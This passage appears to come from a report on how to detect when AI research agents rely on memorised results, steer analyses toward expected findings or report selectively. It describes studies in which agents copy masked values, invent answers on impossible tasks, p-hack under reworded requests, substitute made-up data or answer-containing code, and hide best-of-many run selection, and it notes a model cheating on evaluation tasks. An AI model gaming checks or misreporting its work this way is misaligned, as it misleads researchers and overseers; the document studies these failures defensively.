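*Automated Reproducibility Assessments in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* tested for recall of published effect sizes by giving the model the reference and the claim without the data, then flagging answers within 0.05 of the published d. This test would not flag a model that had memorized only that the effect was large and positive.

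The wording of the prompt and the number of attempts also matter. Haklay and colleagues got their list of heads by naming the circuit and giving an example, so several cues are worth trying, such as the paper's title, authors, dataset and claim. If a model recalls an answer in one attempt out of ten, five attempts will miss it 59% of the time and thirty will miss it 4% of the time.

Some auditors instead use statistical detectors, which estimate, from a model's word probabilities, whether a text was in its training data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes these detectors as noisy and contested.

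### Hiding the published values

An agent often needs the paper to know what method to follow, but the paper also contains the answers. *ReplicationBench* used a language model to rewrite each paper with the relevant numbers masked, then used a model to search the result for any that remained. This cost less than $5 per paper.

When the developers left the values in the papers, several models copied them, often after failing to compute the answer and despite explicit instructions not to. The developers report that some agents gained 15–20% or more. In percentage points, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained that much (27 points). Three others gained between 7 and 9 points, and the remaining three scored slightly lower than they did with the values masked. The unmasked scores come from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. The largest gain is still a good reason to mask papers routinely.

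Masking cannot remove anything from the model's memory. It can also leave the conclusion in the text, since a sentence such as "the policy greatly reduced treatment" reveals the direction of the effect without giving a number. An agent with web access may also find the original paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that this can inflate scores even on a benchmark that was uncontaminated when its makers built it. Wan and Zhu allowed web searches but blocked the source of each task, and they discarded any run in which blocked text reached the agent.

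### Degrading the data

If an agent relies on the data, damaging them should damage its results. Haklay and colleagues tested this on the circuit that Claude knew. They shuffled the results of each experiment and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

Result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the systems received the real evidence, and at α = 1 they received only the shuffled version. Scores fell clearly only when α exceeded 0.7. The systems therefore used the evidence, and the researchers conclude that memorisation alone cannot explain their performance.

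It is less clear why the scores held up until then. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have found the pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the right name in each of ten sentences. At α = 0.7, that name keeps 27% and a random word gets 63%. The random word looks more important in a single sentence, but if each sentence is shuffled separately, that word keeps changing while the right name always gets at least 27%. An analyst could still find the pattern by comparing the sentences. Running the same test on a circuit Claude doesn't know would help distinguish the two explanations.

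A fall in the score does not rule out recall either. A model that has memorized the answer may report nonsense when its tools return nonsense, but it might still use the memorized answer when the evidence is clean.

The result is easier to interpret when completely scrambling the data doesn't change it. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested an agent that searches for genes with a strong effect on some property of a cell. It chose 128 genes in each of five rounds and received the results before choosing again. The researchers then shuffled the results so that each gene came with another gene's outcome. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found an average of 53 strong-effect genes across five datasets with the real results and 54 with the shuffled ones. Picking 640 genes at random from about 18,000 would have found about 31. The agent's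 advantage over random selection therefore came from prior knowledge about genes, not from the experimental results.

This finding no longer holds for newer models. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) withheld the labels showing which genes had worked, and every language model it tested did worse without them. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) found that a model adapting neural networks started from its prior knowledge and then adjusted to the results. The test therefore needs repeating for each new model. A sharper version of the test changes the data so that a remembered answer would be wrong. When Wan and Zhu altered the true state of a simulated laboratory, the model's conclusion changed to match in 8 of 10 cases.

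### Comparing papers from before and after the cutoff

In FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues found that agents did not consistently score higher on papers published before their training cutoff. But this comparison can miss many cases where a model already knew the answer.

Publication dates are a rough guide to what a model has seen. A paper that appeared after the cutoff may have circulated earlier as a preprint, and an older paper may be missing from the training data. The later papers may also be harder. Small samples also make the comparison imprecise. If scores on individual papers have a standard deviation of 40 points, the difference in average score between ten older papers and ten newer ones has a standard error of about 18 points, which could easily hide a real advantage of 15 points for the older papers. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 128 papers in each group.

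Adding an older model controls for differences in difficulty between sets of papers. Suppose a newer model beats an older one by 10 points on papers published before both models' training cutoffs, and by 25 points on papers published between the two cutoffs. Only the newer model could have learned the papers in between, so the extra 15 points are evidence that it recalled them. This assumes that the newer model's lead would otherwise be the same on both sets of papers.

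The test cannot detect informed guessing, because a predictable result is as easy to guess in a paper published after the cutoff as in one published before it. The same is true of methods that a team uses in paper after paper.

### Why passing a recall test does not exclude partial familiarity

A recall test asks the model to state a result. Even if the model can't state it, partial familiarity can still affect its analysis.

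Haklay and colleagues asked Claude several times about the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, and each time Claude replied that it did not recognise the circuit. It then suggested that some attention heads might link each object to its box, others might find the box named in the question, and the last ones might copy that box's object to the end. The published analysis describes broadly the same mechanism. Claude may have remembered related circuits or worked out the mechanism by reasoning. The researchers point out that the literature describes only a few well-established behaviours, so there are not many hypotheses to choose from. In either case, Claude could have matched much of the published account without running an experiment.

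The newer results from Wan and Zhu are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 could name the source of nine tasks but did not recall the conclusions. It scored about the same on those tasks (43.3) as on the 22 whose source it did not recognise (43.2). Claude Fable 5.2 scored lower on tasks whose source it could name (49.0) than on those whose source it could not (58.7). These groups are small, though, and a model could remember a method without being able to name the paper it came from.

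A tester can check for partial familiarity with a paper by asking the model for a plan instead of an answer. The tester describes the dataset without supplying it, and asks which records to exclude, which variables to adjust for and which method to use. The tester then compares the model's plan with the published analysis and with plans from competent people who have not read the paper. A standard method chosen by both the model and most of the people is no sign of familiarity. But if the model's plan includes an odd exclusion that appears in the paper and in nobody else's plan, the model has probably been exposed to the paper or something based on it.

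Another option is to disguise the study and run the agent again. It is better to change only what identifies the study, such as the hospital's name, the years and the order of the columns, than to replace all the variable names with codes. Even a sound analyst needs to know what the variables mean, so codes could reduce matches whether or not the agent already knew the answer.

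## Checking whether the analysis was steered towards the expected result

A published result can influence an agent even if the agent does not remember it. If the user mentions the result in the prompt or attaches the paper, the agent can run real code on real data and still reach the expected answer, because it can stop once its output matches.

Suppose the agent in the neonatal example knows that the study found a cut of 20 points. Its first analysis gives 13, so it looks for a mistake, restores the 30 records it had dropped, gets 20 and stops looking. If its first result had been 20, it would probably never have checked those records. If they are duplicates, the agent has put an error back into the analysis because doing so gave the expected number.

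The final result can be wrong even if every correction is right. Suppose the correct d is 0.25 and the published one is 0.40. The agent's code has one error that adds 0.15 and another that subtracts 0.15, so the errors cancel and its first result is 0.25. Since this differs from 0.40, the agent searches the code, finds the error that lowers the estimate and fixes it. The result is now 0.40 because the other error is still in the code.

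*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst who cannot find the truth from one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. More skill does not fix the second problem, because a better programmer can try more analyses, and each of them will look reasonable.

### How a search produces agreement from noise

Suppose the true effect is zero, the published effect is d = 0.40, and an analyst accepts anything within 0.10 of it. One search might go like this (the figures are invented):

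| Attempt | Change to the analysis | d | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.04 | Looks for a problem |
| 2 | Removes extreme values | 0.13 | Keeps looking |
| 3 | Adjusts for age | 0.09 | Keeps looking |
| 4 | Takes the logarithm of the outcome | 0.22 | Keeps looking |
| 5 | Uses only complete records | 0.36 | Stops |

Many researchers would defend the fifth analysis, and someone who saw only that one would count it as a match.

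To see how often this happens, suppose the estimates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.20. Half of the variance comes from the sample, which stays the same throughout the search, and half from the analyst's choices.

| Most analyses the analyst will try | Searches that end in a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 40% |

If a sound analyst would match the published result 45% of the time, a match is about 7 times as likely to come from a sound analyst as from someone analysing pure noise who gets one attempt. If the person analysing noise gets twenty attempts, this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1, so a match is almost no evidence that the analysis was sound.

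A larger simulation comes from *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying p-hacking (searching for an analysis that gives a significant result). One of its procedures tries up to 60 analyses in random order and stops at the first with p below 0.05. On simulated data with no effect, it reported a significant result 68% of the time. A significant result is easier to reach than a particular number, but in many comparisons with published studies, a significant effect in the right direction is enough to count as agreement.

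### The precedent in physics

Physicists have had this problem when measuring physical constants. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared historical measurements and recommended values with later, more accurate ones, and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors.

Measurements of the speed of light once clustered around a wrong value. Those published between 1935 and 1941 fell between about 299,768 and 299,776 kilometres per second. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is 299,792, which differs from Birge's by about four times his stated uncertainty. Measurements reached it only around 1950, with new methods based on microwaves and radar.

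In a 1974 speech, Richard Feynman used measurements of the electron's charge to describe how such clusters can form. Robert Millikan's measurement was slightly too low, and Feynman said that later physicists looked hard for errors when their values were far above Millikan's but less hard when they were close. This is an anecdote, and clustering does not prove that anyone steered a result, because physicists who used similar equipment may also have shared errors.

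The remedy is blind analysis, in which the analysts cannot see how close they are to the expected value until they have finished. In the 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in his apparatus, which he had his machinist set near 340 degrees without telling him the exact figure. Dunnington measured the angle only after completing the rest of the analysis. Particle physicists now often blind themselves by having a computer add a secret number to the result.

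### What happens when an agent can read the paper

Alizadeh and colleagues measured this kind of influence with their social-science benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench. Ten of its 221 tasks are impossible because the data they need are missing, so the correct answer is "No Data". For example, one study estimated how many people in Germany and the United States had cheated on a survey, but its public files contain only the German sample. An agent can compute the German figure and should say that it cannot compute the American one. But if it has the paper, it can copy the American figure from there.

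The researchers ran every task three times under each of three conditions. In the third, they gave the agent the paper and told it to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Condition | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
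| Data and code only | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Paper added | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Paper and instruction added | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

Adding the paper raised overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points, but on the impossible tasks it lowered Claude Code's accuracy by 37 points and Codex's by 10. Each agent gave only 30 answers on those tasks (ten tasks, three runs each), so the drops amount to 11 more wrong answers from Claude Code and 3 more from Codex.

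When Claude Code had the paper, adding the instruction did not clearly reduce its accuracy on impossible tasks. It gave 21 right answers (70%) with the instruction and 19 (63.3%) without it, while Codex fell from 27 right answers to 18. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the instruction reduced Claude Code's accuracy from 100% to 70%, but the agent scored 100% without the paper, so the fairer comparison is with the 63.3% it scored with the paper alone.

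The instruction also made Codex look better overall. The share of tasks it left unanswered fell from 17.8% to 0.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the pressure to reach a result made it persist through software errors. A tester who looked only at the total score would have concluded that the instruction helped, and would have missed the invented answers.

Names alone may have a similar effect. On 54 social-science tasks from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, both agents scored 100% when they could see the papers' titles and authors. With the names removed, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that visible names let agents retrieve answers instead of computing them. That may be right, but the share of tasks Codex failed to finish also rose from zero to 16.7%, which accounts for most of the drop in its score. Removing names from scripts and file paths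 might have broken some of the code.

### Similar estimates, opposite verdicts

In these tasks the agent mostly ran code that someone else had written. A companion study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, let agents design the whole analysis. The agents examined whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already tested on the same data. Claude Code and Codex each did the analysis 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with one that told them to select the results most favourable to the hypothesis.

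The study separates the design of an analysis (the choice of variables, sample and statistical model) from the conclusion drawn from its estimates. The prompt affected the two very differently.

| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly in the expected direction | Runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to find support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
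| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to find support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed only slightly, possibly by chance, but it went from mostly rejecting the hypothesis to almost always supporting it. Under the neutral prompt, it had fitted an average of 53 models per run, about ten of which would have been significant in the expected direction. A run therefore usually contains enough results to support either verdict, depending on which ones the agent emphasises.

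Making the agent state in advance what would count as support might prevent this. Eleven of the 20 plans Claude Code wrote under the neutral prompt contained such a rule, for example requiring a significant effect on at least four of six outcomes. Only eight plans did under the other prompt, and the study attributes the change in verdicts mainly to the missing rules.

The study's counts suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. Under the steering prompt, 18 of the 20 runs supported it, and only 12 had no rule, so at least six of the eight with a rule must have supported it. In one run, for instance, the agent concluded that the hypothesis was supported because 16 of the 18 main effects were in the predicted direction, whether or not they were significant. A rule offers little protection if the agent writes it after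 reading what the user wants. It is safer for someone else to write the rule and for a short script to apply it to the estimates.

In another test, the agents were told that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, but weren't asked to find evidence for it. This changed some of their methods but not their average estimates, and the number of supportive verdicts rose only slightly, from 2 to 5 runs for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex.

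The human teams showed a different pattern. The third of teams most opposed to immigration found an average effect of −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for the neutral third, but two of the 24 teams in each group supported the hypothesis. The difference in estimates is tiny, and the teams' views may not have caused it. Still, a check designed to catch biased people might look only at the estimates and miss what Claude Code did.

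### Requests that agents refuse and requests they accept

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested the same two products more widely in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, running 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on four published papers that had found no significant effect. Alizadeh and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that agents usually behave consistently under normal prompts. According to the documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, both agents refused a direct request for significant results and called it misconduct. But when the researchers presented the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents complied, writing programs that tried many combinations of settings and ranked the results by significance.

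An agent's refusal of a crude request to steer an analysis is weak evidence that it will resist a subtler one. Tests for steering should therefore use several wordings, including ones that a well-meaning colleague might write.

The effect of a search also depends on how many choices the study leaves to the analyst. *p-hacking-skills* reports another simulated search on data with no effect, this time starting from a sensible analysis and changing one choice at a time. The search reached p < 0.05 in 33% of datasets for one common design and 97% for another, regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. In that design the analyst must decide how close to the cut-off a case must be, among other things, and each decision gives the search another choice to vary.

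Framing mattered much less in the test on 180 published studies, where asking for a supportive or a sceptical analyst barely changed the conclusions. Those prompts described an attitude, and each run had to submit a single analysis. A stated belief also had little effect in the immigration study. Agents seem fairly resistant to being told what to believe, but much less resistant to being told to search through analyses and select among them.

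### Hiding the reference from the agent

The simplest protection is to hide the expected result from the agent, as Kohler and colleagues did by masking the published numbers. Their best agents still got most of the signs right. They could not have done this by copying or aiming at numbers they couldn't see, although they may still have guessed the signs.

If the agent has to know the published result for some other reason, a tester can use blind analysis. For a linear regression, the method is to add a secret number δ to the outcome of everyone in the treated group:

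Blinded outcome = real outcome + δ × treatment

Here treatment is 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else, so the estimated effect shifts by exactly δ and its standard error stays the same. Suppose the published effect is 0.40 and δ is −0.55. The agent gets −0.29 but cannot tell whether this is close to the published value. Once the agent has finalized its analysis, the tester subtracts δ and gets 0.26. The agent can still see how much each choice changes the estimate, so it can look for mistakes as usual.

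This does not work for a yes-or-no outcome such as the treatment in the neonatal study. There, the agent could write its code using a copy of the data with the outcomes shuffled, and someone else could run the finished code once on the real records. But shuffling also hides real problems. For example, the agent would not see that every newborn without a birth weight had received the treatment, which is a good reason not to drop those records.

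Another test measures the steering directly by giving the agent false reference results. Some runs receive a high value and others a low one, with everything else the same. Then

Pull = (average result with the high value − average result with the low value) / (high value − low value)

A pull of 0 means that the reference had no effect on the agent's results, and a pull of 1 means that the results changed by as much as the reference did. If the false reference values are 0.70 and 0.10, and the agent's average results are 0.33 and 0.24, the pull is 0.09 / 0.60, or 0.15. With 20 runs for each value and a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, the standard error of the pull is about 0.05. The tester should disguise the study before the runs, because a false value may have less effect on a model that has memorized the true result.

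A user can still steer the agent by changing the prompt and starting again until the results match the expected ones, and the log of the final session will not show the earlier attempts. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes a safeguard for studies that use a model to generate or label data. Researchers would commit to an analysis in advance and run it on a model that has not been released yet, so they could not tune the prompt to that model. This delays the study, and the new model may respond badly to a prompt that was reasonable for the old one.

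### Checking the route as well as the answer

To show whether the agent kept trying analyses until one matched the paper, a full log should record every analysis it ran, in order, with the result and the reason for each change. The tester can then compare how often the agent stopped after a matching result with how often it stopped after a mismatch. If it stopped after 80% of matches and 15% of mismatches, it was probably using the expected result to decide when to stop. Reading the corrections also helps, because an agent that debugs only the analyses that disagree with the paper will leave errors in the ones that agree.

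With a log, someone can also repeat the search on data with no effect. In one example from *p-hacking-skills*, the best analysis had a p-value of 0.001. The developers repeated the same search on 200 datasets with no effect, and in about 64% of them it found a p-value at least as low, so the original result could easily have come from noise.

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combines a log with a holdout test, which evaluates the final method on data not used in the search. In its example, agents looked for better ways to combine economic forecasts and found methods that beat the original study's benchmarks. The holdout helps separate real improvements from ones that only fit the data used in the search. It works only if the agent cannot test against it repeatedly, because repeated testing would make the holdout part of the search.

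Logs can be long, and an agent can depart from the planned method without mentioning it. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ABE-Ralph, a system that audits machine-learning experiments for such departures. The paper describes agents that used less data or training than the paper they were working from required, without saying so. Other agents could not get part of the method to work and replaced it with a function that already contained the answer. Others tested a method at too small a scale for its advantage to appear and concluded that it did not work. In all these cases, the code can run without errors and produce plausible numbers.

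ABE-Ralph starts by turning the paper into a written contract that lists the claims, data, essential components, comparison methods and measures. The contract also limits how the agent may solve problems. If the computer runs out of memory, for example, the agent may process fewer images at a time but may not shrink the images. After the run, the system makes three checks:

- The numerical check asks whether the new method beats or loses to the comparison method, as in the paper, and whether its score is within a set percentage of the published one.
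- The logical check compares the contract with the code's behaviour and the logs, to catch tricks such as typing in a result.
- The structural check compares the organisation of the new code with that of the reference method and confirms that the required components are there.

A run passes only if it passes all three checks. Yu and colleagues report that 93% of 30 runs across 12 areas of machine learning executed robustly, but this figure doesn't measure how many runs were faithful to the paper. They also identified five types of failure in the same runs.

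The numerical check is a problem when testing for steering, because an analysis must agree with the published result to pass. A faithful run that exposes a mistake in the paper would fail. It would be better to report the logical and structural checks separately, and ideally to have them done by an auditor who does not know the published numbers. The structural check is best suited to reproductions, because a robustness reanalysis should not be faulted for using a different but defensible method.

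### Asking the agent to look for ways the claim could fail

The measures so far are meant to stop an agent from favouring the expected result. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose a standard under which an agent that supports a claim must also search for ways the claim could fail and report what it found. The agent would suggest other explanations and run the checks most likely to overturn the result if, for example, confounding or an arbitrary choice in the analysis had produced it. Journals would ask for a runnable copy of the analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim.

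They argue that researchers used to have an excuse for skipping such checks, because a serious attempt at refutation took time away from writing another paper. An agent that needs almost no time to produce an analysis can attempt a refutation just as quickly.

To show why this is needed, they gave two agents the same data from NHANES, the American health survey, and opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded. The table gives both results as the change in a 27-point depression score for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre.

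| Goal | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find fewer symptoms | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no relationship | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The verdicts conflict much more than the numbers do. The second interval is more than twice as wide as the first and includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis could not have ruled out the first one's effect. This points to a weakness in the proposal, because an agent told to break a claim can choose an imprecise analysis and report that the effect has gone. Before the agent runs a check, it should therefore have to state what result would count against the claim and show that the check could detect an effect of the claimed size.

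Running many checks also produces false alarms. If a sound claim faces 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of failing by accident, it will fail at least one 64% of the time. Even when refutations are easy to generate, somebody has to judge them, and most of the issues flagged in The Economist's exercise with economics papers were not serious.

A statistical method can limit chance findings when an agent decides for itself how many tests to run. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues built in 2025, which derives testable consequences from a hypothesis and tests them one after another. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect, and the agent can multiply the e-values from successive tests. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however the agent decides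 when to stop. For example, four tests with e-values of 3, 0.8, 4 and 2.5 give a product of 24, which passes the threshold of 20. The 5% limit holds only if the agent includes every test and each e-value remains valid given the earlier results.

POPPER did about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates in a fraction of the time. But its tests use existing databases, and Fa and Culjak argue that this leaves the main problem unsolved, because a flaw in the data can affect both the claim and the attempts to refute it, allowing the claim to pass every test. They therefore want agents to design experiments that would give different results under competing explanations, and expect automated laboratories to eventually carry them out. Such experiments would be far more expensive than analysing the same data again.

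## Counting the comparisons that were not reported

Even if nobody steers an agent, its results can appear to agree with earlier studies because whoever reports the comparison chooses which matches to mention. Suppose an unsound analysis has a 30% chance of matching any one earlier study, and ten independent studies have addressed the question. The chance that it matches none of them is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. It therefore matches at least one about 97% of the time, which lets its author truthfully write that the result agrees with published research.

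A sound analysis that matches each study 90% of the time will nearly always match at least one. But the more studies there are to choose from, the more likely an unsound analysis is to match one too, so a single match does less to distinguish between them.

| Studies to choose from | Unsound analysis matches at least one | Sound analysis matches at least one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
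| 1 | 30% | 90% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 66% | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 83% | Over 99.9% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 97% | Over 99.9% | 1.03 |

"In line with three earlier studies" means little unless the reader knows how many studies the author checked. If the ten studies were independent, the unsound analysis would match three or more of them 62% of the time. If all ten used the same data and got the same answer, the chance of a match would stay at 30%.

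### Where selection enters

Choosing which studies to cite is only one form of selection. The table gives invented examples for the neonatal study, in which the published cut was 20 points.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Which studies to cite | Five hospitals have published results, and the author cites the two that found a similar cut |
| Which outcomes or subgroups to compare | The overall results differ, so the author compares premature babies only |
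| Which runs to keep | Ten runs give cuts between 4 and 21 points, and the author reports the run that gave 19 |
| Which failures to exclude | The agent crashes on three hospitals' records, and the author leaves those hospitals out |
| Which tolerance to set | The gap turns out to be 7 points, and the author then decides that 8 is close enough |

Five studies, four outcomes and three runs give 60 possible comparisons. If each independently had a 5% chance of matching numerically by luck, at least one would match 95% of the time. Real comparisons overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

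Agents can select results themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the researchers removed the selection that fell outside the task's rules.

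The treatment of failed or invalid runs can matter even more. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on some tasks, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
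|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

Leaving out the doubtful attempts raised the estimate sixfold. It also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

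### How the Kosmos results were chosen

The paper on Kosmos presents seven discoveries. Three of them, including the one about metabolites in cooled mouse brains, reproduce earlier findings. Mitchener and colleagues describe the other four as new contributions. They don't say how many runs Kosmos made in total or how they chose the seven.

There were clearly other runs. Mitchener and colleagues write that the focus and results of preliminary runs on the mouse-brain, heart and diabetes data varied with how people had prepared the data, and add "data not shown". The prompt for a fourth discovery, about solar cells, includes a warning that Kosmos had previously miscalculated a performance measure. In the company's announcement, Rodriques and Hinks say they often run Kosmos several times on the same objective to sample different lines of research.

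People also made choices within a run. For a discovery about Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles and wrote reports after cycles 8 and 35. The researchers found the earlier report more cohesive, wrote new titles and summaries based on it, and had Kosmos generate a final report from those. In the study of nerve-cell wiring, they left out four of the 16 fits, which had impossible values. With those four counted, at most 12 of the 16 fits could have matched.

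Many of these choices may have been sensible. Early runs can show which file format works best, and the researchers explain why they set the four fits aside. How much the missing count matters depends on the claim. Seven well-documented cases are good evidence that Kosmos can sometimes produce such findings, because luck alone would rarely reproduce a detailed one. But Mitchener and colleagues also write that Kosmos can "reliably uncover true and interesting phenomena", and nobody can judge reliability without knowing how many runs found nothing useful.

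Their other general evidence is the expert check of 102 statements. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Basis of the statement | Upheld | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Combination or interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Mitchener and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this breakdown, because the overall accuracy of 79.4% doesn't show how low the weakest category is. A discovery usually depends on interpreting several results together, so that category's 57.9% is probably a better guide to how accurate a discovery will be. Mitchener and colleagues also say that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong.

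The check had some good safeguards. The experts couldn't see Kosmos's code, and their instructions describe the statements as a random sample. But the statements came from only three reports, which Mitchener and colleagues call "representative" without explaining how they picked them. The interpretation group had only 19 statements, so the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 34% to 80%. The experts also had to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct, so a reasonable inference from a faulty analysis could be counted as accurate.

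In *When AI Does Science*, an outside test of Kosmos, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) reported less favourable results along with the good ones. They examined three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about the effects of radiation, compared each with random sets of genes, and classed one as well supported, one as uncertain and one as false.

This tally also depends on whether one counts hypotheses or genes. The hypothesis classed as well supported named two genes, CDO1 and OGT, each supposed to predict part of the response of breast cancer cells to radiation. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, which only 0.39% of random genes equalled. OGT had a correlation of 0.23, which 34% of random genes equalled. If the two genes count as separate claims, one of four claims was well supported instead of one of three.

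Nusrat and Nusrat used the same datasets as Kosmos, which they acknowledge as a limitation. This overlap matters for CDO1 because Kosmos may have picked that gene for its high correlation. In a dataset of 20,000 genes (an illustrative number), about 78 would have a correlation at least as high. A fair test of CDO1 would use new cells.

### An experiment on two AI scientist systems

One can study selection more directly by building a task in which it leaves a visible trace. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, did this for two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. They tested for four faults:

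- choosing easy benchmarks
- letting test data leak into training
- reporting only the flattering measures of performance
- choosing which experiment to report by its test score (post-hoc selection)

The task was invented so that the systems could not have seen it before. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes that a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The system has to develop a program that learns the rule from examples.

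To test how the systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and listed them in random order. Each system had to pick four. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly when the list contained only names. When the list also included the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones, the share of its choices from the easiest fifth rose from 18% to 47%.

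To detect leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a clearly higher score would suggest that it had seen the test answers. They ran each system 20 times. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the expected score in five runs, reaching as high as 100%, and Agent Laboratory slightly exceeded it in one. In these runs, the systems had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with made-up data, rather than using the test answers, and they did not always report this in their papers. A reader who compared such a score with earlier results would be comparing scores on different data.

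For the third fault, the systems could use two equally valid measures of accuracy, one weighted towards sequences with many shapes and the other towards sequences with many colours. Luo and colleagues corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower, then checked whether the systems left it out. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure came first in the instructions. It reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where that came first, whether or not it was the higher one, and both measures in 17 of the 20 runs where the colour measure came first. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, often substituting measures of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but arbitrary choices like these can still make a comparison with earlier work misleading.

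### Detecting selection by test score

The clearest fault was post-hoc selection. Researchers normally fit a method on training data, tune it on validation data, and use the test data once at the end. Choosing among methods by their test scores inflates the reported score. If five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and chance moves each test score by about 2 points, the best of the five will score 72.3% on average.

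Both systems use a language model to judge candidate experiments and decide which to take further. Luo and colleagues collected five candidates from each of 20 projects. Candidate 1 had the best training, validation and test scores, and candidate 5 the worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that candidate 1 had the worst and candidate 5 the best, and left everything else alone. A judge that ignored test scores would choose as before. Here is how often each system chose each candidate, in 200 trials per condition:

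| Candidate | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose candidate 5 with the original scores, but chose it almost half the time when candidate 5 had the best test score. Agent Laboratory changed its choices less, though still substantially. The 200 trials are ten repeats of each of 20 projects, so they are weaker evidence than 200 separate projects would be, but this repetition doesn't easily explain such large shifts.

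The language models in these systems are now outdated, and a newer one might judge better. But the risk comes from the design, because both systems show the judge the test scores before it chooses. Hiding those scores until the end would remove the risk.

### What the logs and code reveal

A finished paper usually contains little trace of such choices. Luo and colleagues measured how much it helps an auditor to see the logs and code as well. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and asked a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to identify those. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted examples of both.

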